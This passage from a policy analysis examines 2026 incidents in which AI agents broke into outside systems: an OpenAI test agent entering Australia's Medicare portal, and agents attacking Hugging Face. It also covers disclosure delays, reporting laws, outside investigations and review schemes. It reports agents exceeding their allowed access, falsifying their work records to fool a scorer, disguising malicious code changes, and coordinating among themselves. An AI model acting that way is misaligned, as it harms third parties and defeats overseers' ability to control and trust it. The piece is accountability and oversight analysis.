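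Research ethics protects people, but most of the targets were companies, which complicates the question. Epoch's managers could agree to further tests on a copy of its website. They could also warn their employees that the next message from a colleague might come from an agent, whereas a volunteer on an open-source project has no manager to give that warning.

Even where advance consent is impossible, evaluators can tell people afterwards what happened to them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. Notifying them was close to the debriefing that the Zurich team did not give. In its account, Anthropic says that it notified the package registry and tried to reach the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It does not say who owned the other 14 systems that ran the malicious package, or whether the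 owners know.

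## The Australian Medicare portal and the duty to report an incident

Within days of identifying the incidents, Anthropic began contacting the organisations its models had entered. In another case that summer, OpenAI waited four weeks before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI largely decided for itself whether to report the breach, when and to whom.

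### The breach and the email

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to find information online about public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to Medicare's statistics portal, which researchers use for aggregated data, and got past the restrictions there. Searching the internet was part of the agent's task, so it did not need to escape from a sandbox.

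OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords.

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident |
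| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff saw the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline |
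| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at a press conference in New York |

OpenAI found the breach only because, after the attack on Hugging Face, it searched the records of billions of training and test runs for similar behaviour. Services Australia had not noticed the breach, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that it might have stayed undiscovered without the company's email.

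The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Meanwhile, the portal stayed online with the same weakness. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

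The choice of inbox is easier to understand, because security researchers often report flaws in a stranger's website that way. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. But OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent, and the email gave senior officials no reason to look at it.

The government was slow too. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. A 2024 audit had already found the agency's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. A legal deadline for sending a report does little good if nobody at the receiving agency is responsible for reading it and passing it on.

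### The apology and the parliamentary hearing

When Albanese announced the breach, Marles said that the agent's activity at three other agencies appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But on 28 September, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised because its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". By a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

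Altman declined to appear at the hearing and sent Kwon. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon's main concession, that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would now notify anyone affected immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened, and then send regular updates. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that the company also promised a task force with independent Australian experts and help with the country's cyber defences.

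Kwon said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper contact with the internet. This technical change may be the most useful one. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he credited it with letting the company alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. If he was right, OpenAI was detecting hacks much faster, but one of its agents had also got into another government system months after the Medicare breach.

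Searching old records is much more expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models examine about 50 petabytes of data, in a review going back to November 2025. It also said it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website.

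Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting and conceded that reporting was still voluntary, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Not every developer discloses incidents unprompted. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, say that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

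### The Australian government's response

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It published the recommendations but not the review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The public therefore does not know what the reviewers concluded about OpenAI's conduct or the agency's.

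Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes recommendations that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, and explore protections for developers and others who report incidents or near misses. The government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it quickly.

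None of this is law yet. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027 and has not said how many days companies would get to report an incident. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach "minor", while the government called the disclosure "inadequate" in its press release. Both can be true, because a company has to decide whether to report an incident before anyone else can check how serious it is.

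### Four laws and their deadlines

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed laws that cover the most capable models. Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report incidents like these.

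The table lists each deadline and the date it would have fallen on, counting from 12 August, if the Medicare breach had qualified.

| Law | In effect from | Deadline | Latest date for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 27 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August, had the law been in effect |
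| Illinois' SB 315 | Beginning of 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August, had the law been in effect |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |

Any of the fixed deadlines would have brought the report forward by at least two weeks. But the deadlines run from discovery, which came 54 days after the breach, so even a 72-hour limit would have left 57 days between the breach and the report. Only better monitoring could have shortened the time to discovery.

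The definitions matter more than the deadlines. California requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; the law reserves this term broadly for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
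- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

According to Fischer and Presta, New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition.

Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and requires them to report "serious incidents". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

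- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

### Whether either break-in was reportable

The Medicare breach fits none of California's categories. Nobody died or was injured, nobody stole the model, and viewing aggregate health statistics is far from a catastrophe. OpenAI has not reported that the agent tried to deceive the company. SB 53 therefore did not require a report, and the New York and Illinois laws would not have required one either.

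The Hugging Face attack comes closer to being reportable because of the fourth category. Some of those agents falsified entries in their own work records, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking that wasn't designed to provoke deception. But the agents' reasoning suggested that they meant to fool an automatic scorer, and a regulator would also have to show that this revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. Fischer and Presta say that no such incident has clearly met the standard so far.

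The EU definition is broader, but the Medicare breach probably falls outside it too. Services Australia itself took the portal offline as a precaution, so there was no irreversible disruption. The agent apparently saw no personal data, and the portal belonged to a government outside the EU.

The case for a duty to report the Hugging Face attack is stronger. The agents used other people's credentials, downloaded private code and gained administrator access to several computer clusters. A lawyer could argue that this was serious harm to property or a breach of data protection obligations. Commission guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding.

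Commentators disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably does not cover it, and link to a Lawfare article on the subject. That article, Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be, because the law has gaps.

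OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, but this does not show that it had to. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A cautious company therefore has reason to report even when it doubts the law applies.

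"Without undue delay" also leaves room for argument, because OpenAI could say that it needed four weeks to verify the facts. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, is more precise. It gives companies five days to make an initial report after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Medicare breach counted as serious, a report under the code would have been due by 17 August.

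Even a prompt report under these laws might not have reached the portal's owner, Services Australia. The agency needed to know first because only it could fix the portal. A California report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and an EU report goes to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. A developer could therefore meet every deadline without telling the organisation whose system its agent had entered.

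### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq. In some of them, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor their models' use.

The Commission has not named the recipients of the requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report without verifying it, says that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The requests partly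 concerned whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The inquiries raise the question of whether the Act covers such tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents because the companies were running tests. Their reading follows the text, which makes the exemption depend on whether the model is on the market, not on where its actions have an effect. Developers also need to know in advance which rules govern their research, and they cannot if the answer depends on whether the research goes wrong.

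The Commission is proceeding as if the Act applies once a model has left its test environment. The purpose of the exemption supports this, because lawmakers had little reason to regulate research that affects nobody else, and an agent inside another company's computers does affect others. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

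The exemption is a weaker defence for the agents that ran on a released model. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, but nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Testing those agents was not pre-release testing, so OpenAI would need another reason to exclude them. The AI Office could therefore proceed without settling the question of unreleased models, though this argument would not help with an attack by unreleased models alone.

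It is also unclear whether the Act's exemption covers the Medicare test, because OpenAI had deliberately given the agent a task on the live internet. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing is aimed at trials that check whether a system complies with the Act. An internal measurement of a model's abilities fits that definition poorly. The reports about the EU inquiries concern Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models entered, not Medicare.

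There is no finding that either company broke the Act. The AI Office considers the voluntary documents insufficient, but a request for information is a preliminary step. The requests still have legal force, and a developer that ignores one or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

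### Computer-misuse law

A person who did what the agent did to the Medicare portal might face prosecution. Applying the same law to OpenAI is harder, because computer-misuse offences usually depend on intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded their authorised access. OpenAI's staff asked for statistics on medical spending and did not intend a break-in. The agent chose how to get the data, but a court cannot convict it because it is not a person.

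This leaves a gap when a company is careless. Prosecutors could more easily show intent if staff had told an agent to break in, or perhaps if they had watched it break in and let it continue. Intent is much harder to show if nobody was watching, so a company that monitors its agents less may find it easier to show that it had none.

It is unclear whether OpenAI broke Australian law, and no court or prosecutor appears to have decided the question. Marles said in September that the incident "definitely does raise questions" about whether the company broke the law. In November HeadTopics reported that the agent had not broken any current law, but Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a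 crime.

The rapid review suggested that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors would examine the company's precautions, such as whether it had limited the agent's access or had anyone watching the run, and would not have to prove intent.

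Deciding what counts as reasonable is difficult for a technology whose failures still surprise its developers. A vague standard could punish a careful company for an accident it could not have foreseen. However, few of the precautions at issue here are obscure. By June, OpenAI already knew that in other runs its agents had obtained internet access they were not supposed to have, so it could reasonably be expected to watch an agent it was sending onto the internet without the usual safeguards.

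Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to face criminal liability, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". Criminal liability would get executives' attention, but also give them a strong reason not to volunteer evidence of a breach that nobody else had noticed.

### The case against a wide reporting duty

A narrow definition could be widened, but one drawback is the number of reports this could produce. Agents constantly do small things their developers did not intend, and OpenAI and Anthropic have between them searched billions of records. If every misaligned action were reportable, a new regulator could receive so many trivial reports that it missed the serious ones, much as nurses can miss a real emergency among false alarms.

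A duty limited to unauthorised access to someone else's computers would avoid most of this. OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it had notified more than 100 organisations. Its review had by then covered about 11 months of runs, which suggests roughly nine notifications a month. A regulator could handle that number from each of the few companies with such capable models. It could also raise the threshold later, as NHTSA did when it stopped requiring reports of minor car crashes.

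Reports can also expose weaknesses to attackers. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the usual time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If OpenAI had published the details on 12 August, someone else might have used the flaw before Services Australia could fix it. This risk justifies delaying publication, but not delaying telling the owner. A law could require immediate private notice to the organisation affected, a confidential report to the regulator, and a public account once the owner has fixed the weakness. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law.

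Confidentiality needs a time limit, however, because governments can also find silence convenient. On 18 September, a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether OpenAI would publicise the breach. The head of information security at Services Australia later texted the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise it unless both sides consented.

Finally, a report made in the first days may be wrong. Marles's statement that the activity at the other agencies looked normal is an example. A company may fear that regulators or courts will later hold such a mistake against it. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems address this by letting a company file an incomplete report first and complete it later, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). OpenAI's promise to notify people before it has all the facts follows the same approach. This approach works only if someone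 is required to correct the first report. Cruise filed its first report on time, then filed an update that still left out the most important fact.

A wide duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If the deadline starts at discovery and each discovery risks a penalty, a company may prefer not to search its old records. OpenAI searched voluntarily, and the Australian government might never have learned of the breach otherwise. The proposed protection for companies that report promptly would reduce the incentive not to search but not remove it, because even a protected report can damage a company's reputation. A reporting duty would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor agents that can reach the internet, so that a company could not avoid reporting by failing to look.

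## Independent investigation and outside review of AI developers

OpenAI let three outside researchers do part of the investigation into why the attack on Hugging Face happened, on terms that the company largely set.

### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. They planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it estimated was worth about $400,000.

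OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the researchers read came from 7 July or later. The inquiry had seven questions, about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The agreement left out:

- the message boards that agents had used in training since May
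- the takeover of part of OpenAI's own research systems after 13 July
- how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies

The researchers had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for data.

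They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out simple experiments, such as giving the model solvable tasks to see whether it still looked for a way out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers could disclose whether the removals mattered, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. In their private version, they quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30 word for word, and they paraphrased some of the others.

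### Incomplete records and credulous tools

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The two sets partly overlapped. A search for intrusions can easily miss agents that helped to organise the attack without carrying it out. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told The New York Times that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. They learned only on the last day how elaborately the agents had organised themselves.

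If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, it would probably have misled the public. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying more evidence, but investigators who rely on a company to choose what they see may not realise what is missing.

The records had gaps as well as entries that agents had falsified. To measure the gaps, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI had copied the board on 20 July, when agents already had administrator access to the machines it ran on. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from 19 July.

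The researchers gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One copy overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the model "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had described the change as harmless. The model's summary did not make the deception clear. When the researchers had a second copy review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

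In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra told Axios that the researchers did not believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this. More time would have helped them check the model's work, but not do that work themselves. If the average transcript were a million words long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 40 working years to read all the transcripts. Investigators of incidents like this will need AI tools, and should probably compare results from different developers' models.

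### The criticism and the replies

Buck Shlegeris, one of the inquiry's sharpest critics, is chief executive of Redwood Research, the organisation that one of the investigators came from. He told The New York Times that the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem.

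Others objected to OpenAI's control over the report and future access. A company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the same people again. The researchers acknowledge this pressure and say that some of their judgement calls while negotiating over the text took into account that a report might discourage developers from letting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for sharing so much during an ongoing investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the collaboration set "an important precedent" and that the company would improve how it supports such inquiries.

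The researchers were independent enough to contradict OpenAI about the agents' motive. The criticism is stronger on scope, because all seven questions were about the models and the test. None covered why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July.

### Comparison with a transport accident inquiry

The differences from the NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash are mostly legal.

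| | NTSB and the Uber crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | OpenAI's consent |
| Obtaining evidence | Can subpoena records and witnesses | Could ask |
| Subject | The car, the operator, the company and its regulators | The agents' behaviour over 18 days |
| Testing | Examined the road at night and used the same car | Could not run the main model |
| Control of the text | NTSB | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
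| Time to publication | 20 months | Four weeks |

The OpenAI inquiry's one clear advantage was its speed. An account published 20 months after the attack would describe models that developers had long since replaced. But the need for speed does not explain why OpenAI controlled the inquiry's scope, because a public investigator could also publish early findings and continue working.

Some American authorities can compel evidence from AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects it to demand documents and executives' testimony. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, giving them subpoena power (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). The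 FTC or Congress could ask who approved the restart. But both look for wrongdoing, so companies have more reason to be guarded with them than with an investigator that does not assign blame. Neither is set up to work out which part of a model's training caused its behaviour.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR published a proposal for fuller investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly acts against its developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at a minimum review them thoroughly.

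Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were on, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would remove it. For this they would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments in which the agents ran
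- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

The most thorough investigation would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

The inquiry at OpenAI covered much of the first part of this plan but almost none of the second. This is a serious omission because only someone with access to the training data could find out how much the message board affected what the model learned.

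METR's proposal depends on companies' cooperation, and it is not clear who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to qualify. If the developer decided, some important cases would probably never qualify, as OpenAI's first handling of the Medicare breach suggests. An outside body could avoid this by choosing cases from the companies' logs. It would have many to choose from, since METR had documented 44 incidents at four developers by May 2026.

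### Review before a run begins

Because an investigation comes too late to protect the first victim, companies and legislators have proposed several ways for outsiders to examine a developer's precautions in advance or for the government to stop a dangerous system.

| Scheme | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer examines | Who could stop a run | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
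| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic | Six METR employees have access |
| White House Accord | Each company | Whether internal controls and monitoring work | The company | Auditors due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act | The government licenses reviewers | Developers' practices and responses to risk | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | In committee, under revision |
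| AI Kill Switch Act | No outside reviewer | – | Homeland Security Department | In committee |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's architecture.

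UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These are much better terms than the investigators had at OpenAI. Other evaluators get less, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. It also let one METR employee and one Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring system, and they found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

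Anthropic compares its scheme to the inspectors that regulators station inside large banks, but the resemblance is limited because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator and the regulator can give it orders. Under the terms reported so far, METR cannot stop a run. Publication gives it some influence over decisions that take weeks, but none over an agent that is already attacking someone.

OpenAI has proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a large training run. The review would then come early enough to be useful, since the problems that led to the Hugging Face incident began in training. But developers write their own safety cases, so an outside reviewer must be able to reject them.

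Six companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page agreement with President Trump, on 29 September. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to see that the company fixes any problems. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the agreement is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not say what an auditor must test. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors. Her company, Schellman, sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, as does every company that chooses its own auditor.

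CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies that signed the Accord had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. An auditor under the Accord might well have noticed that OpenAI had no rule on who could pause a run, and could have reported this to the board, but could not have made OpenAI wait for an answer.

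Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would let a new Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess developers, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It is the only one of these schemes that combines outside reviewers with a public authority able to stop development, but the threshold is high, and nobody would have described OpenAI's network scan on 27 June as an imminent catastrophe.

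Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may proceed without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

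That last change matters because states have their own plans for outside review. Illinois' SB 315, the law with a 72-hour reporting deadline, also provides for audits. Two California bills from 2025 addressed the reviewers, but neither became law that year. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

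Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. The Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

Yet the bill might not have covered the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill applies to systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during "structured testing". The attack began in a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for less than three days. The requirement to maintain a working off switch is more useful,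 since OpenAI was slow to stop its runs on 19 July, but it would need to cover research runs as well as products.

Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Neither federal bill had reached a floor vote by the start of December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for binding rules on the most advanced models, but calls the timing uncertain while the parties divide control of Congress and the White House.

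### Secrecy

Developers have real secrets, and outsiders may not protect them well. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

A company that removes confidential information from a review can prevent readers from judging it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports on an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than in the terms it announced for embedded evaluators. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and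 list what was missing, but readers largely have to take those conclusions on trust.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues that secrecy is no reason to keep investigators out, since reviewers get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison is a stronger argument for access than for publication. A sensible compromise would be to give a regulator the complete report and let the developer remove only trade secrets from the public version. The regulator would settle any disputes.

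### The shortage of reviewers

METR investigated OpenAI's agents, works inside Anthropic, has run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical support to the EU's AI Office. This shows how few organisations can do this work. It also means METR's blind spots could affect the review of almost every leading developer.

Anthropic has approached other evaluators, including Accenture, SecureBio and Faculty, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A shortage of experienced people is probably a bigger obstacle than money, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Even specialists make serious mistakes. Irregular and AISI, for example, both ran tests in which agents attacked outsiders.

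Some reviews require more common skills. A competent network engineer could check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, and an auditor from another industry could find out who has the authority to stop a run. The few people who can interpret a model's reasoning could then concentrate on that.

### Delay

The November publications show how slow a review can be. In one, METR assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models as of 15 July. By the time METR published, Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If Anthropic had waited for a full review of each, it would have lost months, and a competitor without reviewers might have overtaken it.

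This is a good argument against making every run wait for a report on the whole company, but it is weaker against a short check of containment and monitoring before a risky test, because that check might take a day or two. Embedded evaluators could do it faster, since they would already know the company's systems.

### Dependence on the companies

METR does not take payment for these assessments, and Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and receive no funding from it. But METR still can't study unreleased models unless developers give it access, and the investigators at OpenAI admitted that this dependence affected how they negotiated.

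There is some evidence that METR can still disagree with a host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement was real but fairly comfortable for Anthropic, which did not have to withdraw anything. It would be a harder test if a reviewer wanted to stop a major training run.

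Cotra told Axios that the industry needs rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". A legal right of access would help most with this problem, because a developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by inviting a different reviewer. A licensing system like the FRONTIER Act's would not be enough if companies could still choose the most lenient licensed reviewer. The government could instead assign reviewers and pay them from a levy on all large developers.

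## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Each of these failures began with an assumption that nobody had checked well enough.

| Case | What people assumed | Warning beforehand | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users would not try to corrupt the chatbot | None known | Microsoft |
| Uber, 2018 | The operator would watch the road | Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule | The operator and Uber's managers |
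| Cruise, 2023 | The car would recognise what kind of collision it had been in | None known | Nobody in the car; Cruise, before the trip |
| Epic's sepsis alarm, from 2018 | Epic's accuracy figures would hold at other hospitals | Nurses complained of too many alerts in 2020 | Each hospital |
| Bing chatbot in India, 2022 | The chatbot was ready for users | A user complained on 23 November | Microsoft |
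| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Good ratings meant a good update | Expert testers felt uneasy | Whoever approved the launch |
| Zurich experiment, 2024–25 | Secret AI comments posed little risk | The ethics committee advised obeying the forum's rules | The researchers |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents could not get out of the sandbox | Sightings in May, an alert on 27 June, an outage on 4 July | On-call staff, and whoever approved the restart |
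| Anthropic and Irregular, 2026 | The test network was offline | Signs in logs that nobody had read closely | Either company |
| AISI, 2026 | Agents with internet access would keep to their task | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | AISI |
| Trajectory Labs, 2026 | Agents would only search the website | Published accounts of the earlier break-ins | Trajectory Labs |
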